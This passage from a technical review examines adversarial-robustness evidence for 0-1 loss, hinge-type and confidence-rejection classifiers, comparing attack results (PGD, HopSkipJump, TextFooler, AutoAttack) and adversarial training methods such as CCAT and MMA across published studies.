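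The paper's third network, a binarised network, also has sign activations but learns by backpropagation with an approximate gradient. It needed smaller perturbations than the 0-1 network, and its accuracy was also close to zero under the substitute attack, so sign activations alone don't explain the result. It is only a partial control, though, because it differs from the 0-1 network in both loss and training method. Binarised networks are also hard to evaluate. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* measured accuracies of 4% to 33% for five kinds of them under ordinary PGD, compared with zero for a full-precision network, and developed stronger attacks because the usual gradients are unreliable.

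### Poor transfer without robustness

Xue, Xie and Roshan's transfer study shows that a failed transfer attack can be weak evidence of robustness. It compares two linear classifiers and two networks with 20 hidden nodes. One linear classifier is a support vector machine, whose hinge loss also has a zero-loss region, and the other uses the 0-1 loss. One network uses the logistic loss and the other the 0-1 loss. Each row below gives the accuracies, in percent, on images of airplanes and automobiles altered to fool one of the four, with the perturbation limited to 0.0625.

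| Model the attacker used | Hinge, linear | 0-1, linear | Logistic network | 0-1 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 82.2 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 84.2 |
| Hinge, linear | 0 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
| 0-1, linear | 76.0 | 0.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Logistic network | 0 | 43.5 | 0.4 | 63.7 |
| 0-1 network | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 66.9 |

The linear 0-1 classifier is 41.3% accurate on images made to fool the hinge classifier but only 0.8% accurate on images made to fool it directly, so it is not robust at this perturbation limit. It does better on the hinge classifier's images because its decision boundary is oriented differently.

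FGSM-style attacks are the strongest possible against a linear classifier within an L-infinity limit, so the linear classifiers' accuracies under attacks computed from their own weights are essentially exact worst-case figures, which are rare in this literature. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is zero for the hinge loss and 0.8% for the 0-1 loss. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, it is 11.9% for the hinge loss and zero for the 0-1 loss, although both classifiers were almost perfect on clean digits. The theory of linear classifiers would suggest such low accuracy under attack.

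The 0-1 network's row is less reliable. The attack on it, which tries one hidden node at a time, reduced its accuracy to 66.9%, while images made to fool the logistic network reduced it to 63.7%. An attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who doesn't, so this attack was weak, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge.

Attacks transfer almost perfectly between the hinge classifier and the logistic network. The hinge loss stops penalizing correct examples and the logistic loss never does, so ending the penalty cannot be what blocks transfer. Xue and colleagues suggest that outliers are responsible. The hinge and logistic losses grow with the size of a mistake, so a few badly misclassified images can tilt the boundary, while the 0-1 loss counts each of them as one error. This explanation concerns how a loss treats wrong predictions rather than whether it stops penalizing correct ones.

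The same study ran a substitute attack on the combined votes of 32 runs. The substitute was a logistic network with two hidden layers, retrained over 20 rounds on the target's labels for altered images. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, the attack reduced the logistic target's accuracy from 88% to 7%, and the 0-1 target's from 86% to 58%. With all ten classes, the gap between the two targets was 24 points. On MNIST they hardly differed.

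When the substitute was a linear 0-1 classifier, the attack barely affected any target, including another linear 0-1 classifier that started from the same random seed. The substitute agreed with its target on most clean images but on far fewer altered ones. An attack built on a substitute of the same type can therefore fail even when the target is not robust. Xue and colleagues add that there is no evidence their networks would resist attacks that query the target directly.

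### A retest on 45 pairs of classes

In the doctoral dissertation *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, Xue (2021) ran a larger query test on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 100 images per pair that every network classified correctly. The test compares four kinds of network, each a vote of eight runs, that differ in their combination of loss, hidden units and training method. Each distance below is the median L2 distance for a pair, averaged over the 45 pairs. The last column gives the average accuracy, in percent, of single networks on PGD examples made against other networks of the same kind.

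| Loss | Hidden units | Training | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Accuracy under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Backpropagation | 2.70 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy | Sign | Backpropagation | 3.14 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | Coordinate descent | 1.89 | 0.60 | 68 |
| 0-1 | Sign | Coordinate descent | 2.42 | 1.05 | 76 |

Most of the original gap is gone. Under HopSkipJump, the 0-1 network's average distance is 17% larger than the ordinary cross-entropy network's and 7% larger than that of the cross-entropy network with sign units, though the second difference is not statistically significant. On airplanes and automobiles, the pair used in the first experiment, the medians are 1.16 for the 0-1 network and 1.05 for the ordinary one. The smaller vote and the use of 100 images instead of five may each account for some of the change.

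Under Boundary Attack, the order even reverses, with the 0-1 network below the ordinary one. But the attack's distances are more than twice HopSkipJump's for every network, so it did not come close to finding the nearest adversarial examples, and its ranking is weak evidence. Xue concludes that the 0-1 loss has no clear effect on robustness to these attacks, and that sign units may only slow the search.

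Much of the resistance to transfer comes from replacing backpropagation with coordinate descent, which raises accuracy in the last column from 3% to 68% while the loss and the hidden units stay the same. The 0-1 network's further eight points could come from its loss or its sign units. Coordinate descent may help because it changes one weight at a time, which Xue notes rarely takes the weights far from their random starting values. An attack on one network may then partly follow noise that the next network doesn't share. However, the failed attack between linear classifiers with the same seed counts against this explanation.

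Attacks transferred from a different kind of network provide stronger evidence that the 0-1 loss contributes to robustness. On airplanes and automobiles, PGD examples made against the ordinary cross-entropy vote reduced accuracy to 0.45% for the cross-entropy vote with sign units and 3.7% for the cross-entropy vote trained by coordinate descent, compared with 66.45% for the 0-1 vote. Neither sign units nor coordinate descent alone is therefore enough to block these attacks. The two together might be, but none of the four designs tests this by combining both with cross-entropy.

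The 0-1 vote's protection against white-box attacks comes from voting, because the attacker has to fool most of the members with one perturbation. *ACCURACY OF WHITE BOX AND BLACK BOX ADVERSARIAL ATTACKS* (2023) reports that the 0-1 vote was 31% accurate under white-box PGD, while the other three fell to nearly zero, and it attributes the defence to the loss. But single 0-1 networks don't have this defence. In the dissertation's example of birds and deer, each of the eight networks was at most 0.4% accurate under an attack on its own weights, but 53% to 71% accurate under attacks on the others.

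The cross-entropy networks trained by coordinate descent also differ from one another, yet PGD fooled their vote. Because these networks use ReLU units, PGD can follow the gradient of the whole vote to a perturbation that fools most members at once. Sign units may hide that gradient. If so, a cross-entropy vote with sign units and coordinate descent would look just as robust. The HopSkipJump result makes this explanation hard to dismiss, since a distance of 1.05 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers is about 5/255 each, and PGD was allowed 16/255. Real perturbations are less even, but PGD probably missed adversarial examples for some of the images that were still classified correctly.

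### When the black-box attack is the one that fails

For the dissertation's convolutional networks, the white-box attack is the better test. On airplanes and automobiles, HopSkipJump's median distance was 1.65 for a cross-entropy network with ReLU units, 5.92 for one with sign units in its convolutional layers, and 5.17 for a 0-1 network with the same sign units. By this measure, sign units appear to more than triple robustness.

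PGD with a limit of 16/255 reduced the two sign networks' accuracy to 8.7% and 19.95%. Perturbations within that limit have an L2 length of at most 3.48, so most images have an adversarial example within that distance, and the true median distances can hardly be larger. HopSkipJump overstated these medians by about 50% for the 0-1 network and by 70% for the other.

A large distance measured by a label-only attack is therefore no more trustworthy than high accuracy under PGD. The most reliable estimate of an image's distance to the decision boundary is the smallest successful perturbation that any attack has found.

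### Query attacks on text

Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, tested 0-1 networks on text with TextFooler. The attack needs probabilities, which they supplied by counting votes among eight networks, so only nine values were possible. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy under attack was 51% for the vote of 0-1 networks with one hidden layer, 21.5% for the vote of binarised networks, and zero for a vote of cross-entropy networks with sigmoid units. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 54%, 32.3% and 0.2%.

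Xue and Roshan suggest that vote counts give TextFooler too little information. If so, much of the gain comes from a failure of the attack, like the false robustness that Raina and colleagues produced by saturating a text classifier's probabilities. But a random forest of eight decision trees, which also classifies by combining a few votes, was only 11% accurate under attack on the IMDB reviews and 7.5% on the Yelp reviews. Coarse scores may therefore explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

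The study's convolutional networks provide better evidence of the loss's effect. The table gives their percentage accuracy under TextFooler. The standard design averages each feature over the whole text, while the variant sums only the positive outputs.

| Network | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, averaging | 0.3 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 0-1, averaging | 0.2 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
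| Cross-entropy, summing | 8.5 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| 0-1, summing | 67.9 | 64.6 | 40.9 | 66.7 |

When features were averaged, the 0-1 networks did no better than the cross-entropy networks on IMDB and at most nine points better on the other datasets, even though they also had sign units and a vote of eight. Robustness appeared only with the new method of summing features. If ending the penalty on correct examples directly caused the robustness, the result should not depend so heavily on how features are combined. A label-only text attack would help establish whether summing moved the decision boundary or just made the scores less useful to TextFooler.

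*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Based on Stochastic Descent Sign Activation Networks* (2022), from the same group, found that such networks took larger perturbations to fool than existing models did on MRI, chest X-ray and tissue images. Xue and Roshan also mention a public challenge to break their CIFAR-10 models, which nobody had won by 2024. That is weak evidence of robustness unless we know how many capable attackers tried.

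### Hinge-type losses and fairer tests

For margin losses in deep networks, little black-box evidence exists beyond HEM's low accuracy under AutoAttack and the gains that Li and colleagues reported. Another weakness of the MNIST transfer result in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* is that the substitute was a cross-entropy network, which resembled the cross-entropy baseline more than it resembled the large-margin networks. This gave the new loss an advantage regardless of its robustness.

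A matched-substitute test would remove this advantage. For each target, the attacker would train substitutes with the same loss, units, training method and number of votes, as well as substitutes of the other kinds. An image would count as robust only if every attack failed. If attacks built on another 0-1 vote fooled the 0-1 vote, its resistance to cross-entropy substitutes would have come from the mismatch. If those attacks failed, that would still not prove robustness, since linear 0-1 classifiers resist attacks built on one another but not attacks built on themselves.

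Attacking each network directly with a large query budget would be more informative. Xue leaves open whether the distances for sign networks would keep falling with more queries. One could run HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT from several starting points until neither finds a closer adversarial example, and plot the smallest distance against the number of queries. If the curves for the 0-1 and cross-entropy networks met, the early gap would reflect only a slower search. A gap that remained after both curves had flattened would be better evidence that the decision boundaries differ, especially if white-box attacks found no closer examples.

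The robustness of a single 0-1 network can be measured without attacks. Its 20 hidden signs have about a million possible combinations, each covering a region with flat sides. A computer could find the point nearest to the input in each region with the opposite label, and the smallest of those distances is the exact distance to the boundary.

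## Whether lower confidence helps a classifier reject attacked inputs

The attacks described so far succeed whenever the network gives a wrong answer. If the network can decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, for example by passing an unclear scan to a doctor, an attacker has to make it choose a wrong label with confidence above that threshold.

A training loss could help a classifier reject attacked inputs without moving its decision boundary. Two networks may make the same predictions on every input, yet altering an image may lower one network's confidence and not the other's. Only the first network could reject the altered image for low confidence. Rejection depends on the gap in confidence between clean and altered images, not on the overall level.

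A simple case gives a rough idea of how much a threshold can increase the perturbation an attacker needs. Take a network with two classes that is linear near the image, so that confidence depends only on how far one logit leads the other. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a lead of $t$ and the clean image has a lead of $m$, which is at least $t$ because the network accepts it. To change the label, the attacker has to reduce the lead from $m$ to zero. To get the wrong label accepted, the attacker has to continue to $-t$, which takes a perturbation $1 + t/m$ times as large, or at most twice as large. If the image is 1/255 from the boundary, the attacker needs at most 2/255, well within a limit of 8/255. Deep networks aren't linear, and their confidence could fall much faster on altered images, but only if they are trained to make it do so.

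### HEM under AutoAttack

*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* tests this kind of defence on fifteen combinations of data and network. The smallest network has about 20,000 weights and classifies MNIST digits, and the largest has 87 million and classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The rest use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers trained most networks five times from different starting weights, and trained all of them on unaltered images. They ran AutoAttack in the L-infinity and L2 norms, with the standard perturbation limits for each dataset, and set each network's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the clean test images it classified correctly.

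The paper's score, the detection accuracy rate (DAR), is the share of attacked images on which the network accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{DAR} = \frac{N_{\text{right, accepted}} + N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{N}$$

HEM had the highest average DAR of the five losses tested, which included cross-entropy, LogitNorm and the plain hinge loss. The paper calls HEM's advantage over cross-entropy large and consistent. It gives the averages only on a chart whose scale runs from 10% to 35%, so even HEM mishandled most of the attacked images.

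HEM lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point, a small reduction compared with the one caused by the threshold, which occurs with every loss. A CIFAR-10 network with 94.7% clean accuracy that rejects 5% of its correct answers gives the right answer on only 90.0% of clean images.

The only DAR values printed are for HEM on that CIFAR-10 network, which scored 5.91%, or 6.34% with half the initial learning rate. Both are barely above the 5% that a network would score if it misclassified every attacked image and refused 5% of them at random. The HEM network also misclassified 5.3% of the images before any attack. These images may account for much of the 5.91%, because wrong answers on clean images tend to have lower confidence.

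HEM's average over all fifteen combinations is higher, so some of the other networks must have done better. But one can't tell from DAR whether low confidence was responsible, because it adds correct acceptances to correct rejections.

### A zero-loss region is not enough

The plain hinge loss is a useful comparison for HEM because both have a zero-loss region. They average the errors differently and, in these experiments, used different margins (1 for the hinge loss and 0.2 for HEM on CIFAR-10). As expected, the hinge loss gave clean CIFAR-10 images a much wider range of confidence values than cross-entropy, which gave most of them a confidence near one. HEM and LogitNorm also gave a much wider range than cross-entropy.

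Yet the plain hinge loss was no better than cross-entropy at rejecting images from unknown classes, which suggests that neither a zero-loss region nor lower confidence is enough to improve rejection. The choice of margin probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers used the value that worked best at this task in preliminary tests. They attribute it to poor training. A poorly trained network may be unsure about clean images from classes it knows, so a confidence threshold would reject those along with the unfamiliar ones. The results could differ for adversarially altered images, which this task didn't include.

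Another result suggests that a zero-loss region isn't necessary either. The researchers also trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had 10 or 100 times as many images as the smallest. On these datasets, a loss called DICE, which measures the overlap between predicted probabilities and labels, handled attacked images better than HEM when the confidence score was the largest logit. DICE has no zero-loss region, because it reaches zero only when the probabilities match the labels exactly, which takes infinite logits. HEM did better than DICE on every other measure in this experiment.

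### What the detection score rewards

The DAR can be high for a network with no robust accuracy at all. Suppose three networks each face 1,000 attacked images:

| Network | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Robust accuracy | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 0% | 80% |
| B | 500 | 100 | 350 | 50 | 60% | 55% |
| C | 100 | 800 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 15% |

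Network A scores highest, although it never gives a right answer on an attacked image. If refusals are harmless, A is safer than B because it gives 200 wrong answers instead of 350. C is then the safest of the three, with 50 wrong answers, but it scores lowest because refusing a correct answer counts as a failure under DAR.

When refusing an input does harm, A is nearly useless under attack. If a system that reads road signs refuses every altered sign, an attacker can disrupt it without causing a wrong answer. A fair comparison of losses would report all four counts, since two networks with the same DAR may fail in different ways.

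### Attacks aimed at the threshold

AutoAttack searches for any wrong label, whatever its confidence, so the attacks in the HEM experiments were not designed to pass the threshold. Suppose an attack on a ten-class network has cut the true class's probability to 0.001. The nine wrong classes might share the rest almost equally, which gives a confidence of about 0.11, or one of them might have 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the first input and accept the second, but cross-entropy is 6.9 in both cases, so maximising it does not favour the second. FAB, another of AutoAttack's four parts, searches for the nearest point on the boundary, where the top two classes tie and so neither can have a probability above one half.

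The attack may account for part of HEM's higher score over cross-entropy. When a network's logits are close together, as HEM's small margin encourages, a cross-entropy attack tends to raise all the wrong classes at once. It may then find a low-confidence wrong answer, which the threshold rejects, even if a confident wrong answer exists within the same perturbation limit. In a network with large logits, one wrong class more easily takes nearly all the probability.

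An adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence and designs the attack around it, would maximise the confidence of a wrong class directly:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; \max_{j \neq y}\; p_j(x + \delta)$$

In practice, the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class, keeps the most confident result, and succeeds if its confidence passes the threshold. If the confidence score is the largest logit, the attacker raises $z_j$ instead, while keeping class $j$ the top prediction. When an image is hard to misclassify, an attacker who only wants to lower the DAR can also leave the predicted label unchanged and push the confidence below the threshold.

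*A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* reports results only for the standard AutoAttack, and nobody appears to have published a confidence-maximising attack on HEM. HEM's detection scores are therefore upper limits.

### Confidence after adversarial training

Rejection barely helped an ordinary network when Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) ran an attack of this kind in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly. For each wrong class, they used PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts to raise that class's probability as far as possible, then kept the most confident wrong answer. They did the same to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had trained on perturbations of up to about 0.03. All figures are percentages except those in the first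 two columns of numbers.

| Network | Perturbation limit | Threshold | Fooled without rejection | Fooled with rejection | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.90 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 92.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 0.90 | 11 | 2.2 | 86.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 0.99 | 11 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 0.99 | 21.7 | 3.8 | 75.4 |
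| Adversarially trained | 0.03 | 0.90 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 90.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.03 | 0.99 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 76.5 |

On the ordinary network, a confidence threshold of 0.99 protected four images in 1,000, with perturbations limited to about a third of the usual size. A threshold may therefore give very little protection against an attacker who targets it, unless training has lowered confidence around each image. The result doesn't settle how HEM would do, because HEM spreads out the confidences and its threshold adapts to them.

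After adversarial training, a confidence threshold could stop every attack at a perturbation size of 0.01, but it also refused 27.4% of the clean images. Near the training limit of 0.03, the attack found many more confident wrong answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may search too little of the large region within that limit during training, and that requiring correct answers throughout the region may be too demanding.

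They also explain why adversarial training should make confidence informative. Let $R$ be the average cross-entropy after the worst perturbation of each image. If some perturbation gives a wrong class a probability of at least $p$, the true class has at most $1-p$, so the loss on that image is at least $-\log(1-p)$. An average of $R$ leaves room for only so many losses of that size:

$$\text{share of images with a wrong answer at confidence } p \;\le\; \frac{R}{-\log(1-p)}$$

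For example, if $R = 0.5$, at most 22% of images can have a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong with confidence of at least 0.9, and at most 11% with confidence of at least 0.99. The limit is 72% for wrong answers at any confidence. Adversarial training that is only moderately successful can therefore leave many wrong answers but few confident ones.

The argument depends on how heavily a loss penalises confident mistakes, not on whether it keeps penalising correct predictions. It works almost unchanged for a hinge loss that adds up the errors. If a wrong class has a probability of 0.99, its logit exceeds the true class's by at least 4.6, so the hinge loss is at least 4.6 plus the margin, while cross-entropy is at least 4.6. Squared error on the true class's probability can't exceed one, and Wu and colleagues get a weaker guarantee for it.

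None of this applies to the HEM networks as trained. The guarantee requires a low loss on the worst perturbation of each image, and a HEM network can have zero loss on clean images but a very high loss on slightly perturbed versions of them.

### Training for low confidence on altered images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) builds rejection into the training itself. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, introduced it in 2019. Half of each batch consists of clean images, which the network learns with ordinary cross-entropy. The other half consists of images altered to make a wrong class as confident as possible. On these, the network learns to become less certain as the perturbation grows. The target probability for class $k$ is

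$$\tilde p_k = \lambda\, \mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(1, \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty / \epsilon\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, which worked best on CIFAR-10, the target probability for the true class is 1 on the unaltered image. It falls to 0.41 at a tenth of the perturbation limit and to 0.10, the same as random guessing, at half the limit.

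CCAT and HEM treat overconfidence in nearly opposite ways. HEM stops rewarding confidence on clean images and relies on the classifier being less confident on altered ones. CCAT addresses that gap in confidence directly, by still raising confidence on clean images during training and lowering it on altered ones.

Stutz and colleagues also tested their defence much harder. They set the confidence threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images. Their main attack maximised the confidence of a wrong class over 2,000 steps, with ten restarts, and they added cross-entropy attacks and several black-box attacks. For each image they kept the most confident wrong answer that any attack had found. The error rate counts accepted wrong answers on both clean and attacked images. They used the same measure for ordinary adversarial training, which could reject images by the same rule.

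The strength of the attack mattered enormously. These are the error rates, in percent, on the house numbers of SVHN with a limit of 0.03:

| Attack | CCAT | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps from the clean image | 5.0 | 46.2 |
| 2,000 steps from the clean image | 22.8 | 49.9 |
| 4,000 steps from the clean image | 23.3 | 50.1 |
| 4,000 steps from a random start | 5.2 | 51.8 |
| Worst case over all attacks | 38.5 | 55.6 |

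CCAT's measured error rate was only 5.0% after 200 attack steps, but its true error rate is at least 38.5%. Other attacks added about 15 points even after the error rate from this one had nearly levelled off, rising only from 22.8% to 23.3% between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. Random starts usually help an attack, but here they made it much weaker, probably because a CCAT network gives nearly equal probabilities a short distance from the clean image, so an attack that starts there has little gradient to follow. The HEM experiments did not include a comparable search for confident mistakes, so we don't know how far their scores would fall under one.

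CCAT still kept some of its advantage. The table gives the worst-case error rates in percent. Both methods used only L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03 in training.

| Norm and limit | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 62.3 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 38.5 |
| L-infinity, 0.06 | 93.6 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 46.0 |
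| L2, 1 | 73.9 | 46.2 | 92.0 | 18.5 |
| L1 (sum of all changes), 7.85 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 91.9 | 20.8 |
| L0 (number of changed values), 10 | 74.1 | 20.9 | 73.4 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack both were trained against, and better against attacks in norms not used in training. CCAT's error rate on clean images was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for adversarial training and 7.4% for ordinary training. The gains in the last three rows are less certain than the results in the first two, because Stutz and colleagues used most of their black-box attacks only in the L-infinity norm.

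### Why reliable rejection is hard

A network that reliably rejected attacks could also be used to classify attacked images correctly, so strong claims about rejection are hard to believe for a network with almost no robust accuracy. Suppose a network accepts a clean image and rejects every input within 8/255 of it that it would misclassify. An attacker then alters the image by up to 4/255. The defender can search everything within 4/255 of the altered image for an input that the network accepts. That region contains the clean image, so a perfect search will find an accepted input. Every point in the region is also within 8/255 of the clean image, so the network's answer for the accepted input is the right answer for the altered image.

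Wu and colleagues built a practical version of this, which looks for the most confident point near the input. They tested it on a network that had already gone through adversarial training, with both the attack and the search limited to 0.01. They tried to push each of 1,000 images into each of the nine wrong classes, and 352 of the 9,000 attempts changed the label. The search helped a little overall, restoring the right answer in 94 of those cases but replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 27 cases where the attack had failed.

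By this argument, if one of HEM's networks could really reject every attack within 8/255 on a third of the images, a perfect search would give about 33% robust accuracy at 4/255 without any adversarial training. That is possible but would be remarkable, and a standard AutoAttack run is weak evidence for it. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, 2022) also cites an argument that robust rejection may face the same accuracy limits as robust classification.

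Pang's ideal score for rejecting inputs is the probability that the network gives to the true class. If a network's confidence is 0.9, that probability is 0.9 when the answer is right and at most 0.1 when it is wrong, so the two cases are easy to separate. Rejecting inputs by this score greatly raised accuracy for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But the true class is unknown when the network has to accept or reject an input, so a usable method has to predict the score, and an attacker can target that prediction too.

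A classifier's output can also be used to find clean images that would be easy to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that the output margin can identify these images reliably if and only if it ranks images in the same order as their distance from the boundary. In the adversarially trained networks where the two were strongly correlated, the output margin was a good detector. Only the order matters, so lowering every output margin by the same factor wouldn't affect detection. This method doesn't protect against an attacker who has already altered an image to have a large output margin for the wrong class.

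*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) starts from adversarial training and penalizes each refusal according to how much the attacker altered the input, so a network can't do well by refusing every slightly altered image. Its defence accepts an input only if the prediction stays consistent under small changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the total penalty for errors and refusals by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods, under strong attacks adapted to the defence.

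Another approach gives the network an extra class, "none of the above", for inputs that it should refuse. Ordinary attacks are a poor test of this defence, because an attack that only lowers the true class's score may push the input into the extra class, where it is correctly refused. Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, adapted existing attacks to such networks and showed that adding the class is not enough by itself to defend against them.

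## Stopping on correct examples within adversarial training

In ordinary training, a loss with a zero-loss region stops once the network classifies the unaltered example correctly, perhaps by a set amount. Adversarial training applies the loss to the worst perturbed version of each example, so the loss reaches zero only when the network is correct for every perturbation within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

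The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for a harmful perturbation $\delta_i$. The outer minimisation is the defender's choice of weights $\theta$.

If $L$ is a hinge loss with margin $\mu$, an example has zero loss only if its true class leads by at least $\mu$ everywhere within $\epsilon$ of it. The decision boundary is then more than $\epsilon$ away. If the output margin changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of input change, the distance is at least $\epsilon + \mu/\Lambda$. A hinge loss on clean examples guarantees only $\mu/\Lambda$. Scaling up the logits can make $\mu/\Lambda$ tiny, but it can't remove the $\epsilon$ because it doesn't move the boundary.

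The one-weight classifier with $w = 10$ and $b = -1$ has its boundary at 0.1, very close to the negative example at 0, yet the ordinary hinge loss with a margin of 1 is zero. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can move that example to 0.5, where the output is 4 and the hinge loss is 5. Adversarial training in small steps then lowers $w$ to 8 and $b$ to −5, and stops with the boundary at 0.625. If the weights start ten times larger, the boundary ends at 0.512, which is closer to the example but still beyond the attacker's limit.

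Within adversarial training, if the attacker's search is perfect, stopping does not leave a training example exposed to perturbations within the limit. It can still leave the example exposed to slightly larger ones, whereas cross-entropy would keep pushing the boundary towards the midpoint at 1. The guarantee does not cover test images.

Deep networks struggle to meet the requirement. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes and found that they had difficulty reaching zero error on perturbed training images. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, a ResNet-18 had difficulty reaching zero error even on the clean ones. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training avoids the problem by requiring only low confidence on perturbed images. In standard adversarial training, many examples are never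 classified correctly by a wide enough margin for a hinge loss to stop, so the choice between stopping and continuing affects only the rest.

### An attacker with its own loss

A hinge loss gives an attacker no gradient where the loss is zero, which is a problem in training as well as in testing. PGD may return a harmless image even though an adversarial example exists a little further away, and training then treats the original image as safe.

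Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker and defender need different losses, whichever loss the defender uses. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss, suitably scaled, are upper bounds on the classification error. Lowering them therefore limits the error, but an attacker who raises them may achieve nothing, because the loss can grow while the prediction stays correct. Their attacker instead maximises the logit difference over all allowed perturbations.

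If the maximum is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no perturbation in the region puts a wrong class ahead of the true one. Gradient steps may not find the maximum, but they optimize the right quantity. The method runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so it needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

Robey and colleagues report that this attack matched AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 networks. Networks trained against it were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. They also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

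The argument is about the attacker's loss, so it is not a reason to prefer a defender that stops penalizing correct predictions. It does allow the defender to use a hinge loss, since the attacker no longer depends on that loss's gradient. The attacker's choice of loss still mattered in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 tests, and an attack that misses adversarial examples in testing would miss them in training too.

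### Pushing each example to a set distance

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *MMA Training*, applies the stopping rule directly to the boundary distance $d(x)$. It uses no fixed perturbation limit. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\bigl(0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i)\bigr) \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} L(x_j, y_j)$$

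A correctly classified example adds nothing to the loss once it is at least $d_{\max}$ from the decision boundary. A misclassified example gets an ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image.

The distance is hard to optimise because the nearest boundary point moves whenever the weights change. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the current nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, is enough to increase the distance. The top two classes tie at that point before the update, and the true class leads there afterwards, so the boundary has moved further out. The method finds the point by running PGD and then searching along the resulting direction until the prediction changes.

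The method locates the boundary with a smoothed version of the logit difference, which has the same formula as the encouraging loss. Where this smoothed difference is zero, the true class has a probability of one half, so the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true logit is −0.5, however confident the network is about the clean image. In this objective, the training signal from a correct example ends abruptly at $d_{\max}$ rather than fading as the example moves away from the boundary.

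Ding and colleagues found that training on their objective alone made the loss so flat around each image that PGD had difficulty finding the boundary. They therefore gave one third of the weight to ordinary cross-entropy on every clean image, so an example beyond $d_{\max}$ still has some influence on training.

They compared MMA with standard adversarial training at fixed perturbation limits and with TRADES, which adds to cross-entropy on clean images a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are percentages. An image counted as robust only if the network still classified it correctly under repeated white-box PGD attacks and under PGD examples made on all the other networks.

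| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Standard, limit 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ 20/255 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

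The three MMA rows differ only in the stopping point. Stopping at 12/255 instead of 32/255 raised accuracy by four points on clean examples and by three points under perturbations of up to 4/255, but lowered it by four points at 8/255 and seven at 16/255. So within this method, stopping earlier made the network more vulnerable to large perturbations and less vulnerable to small ones.

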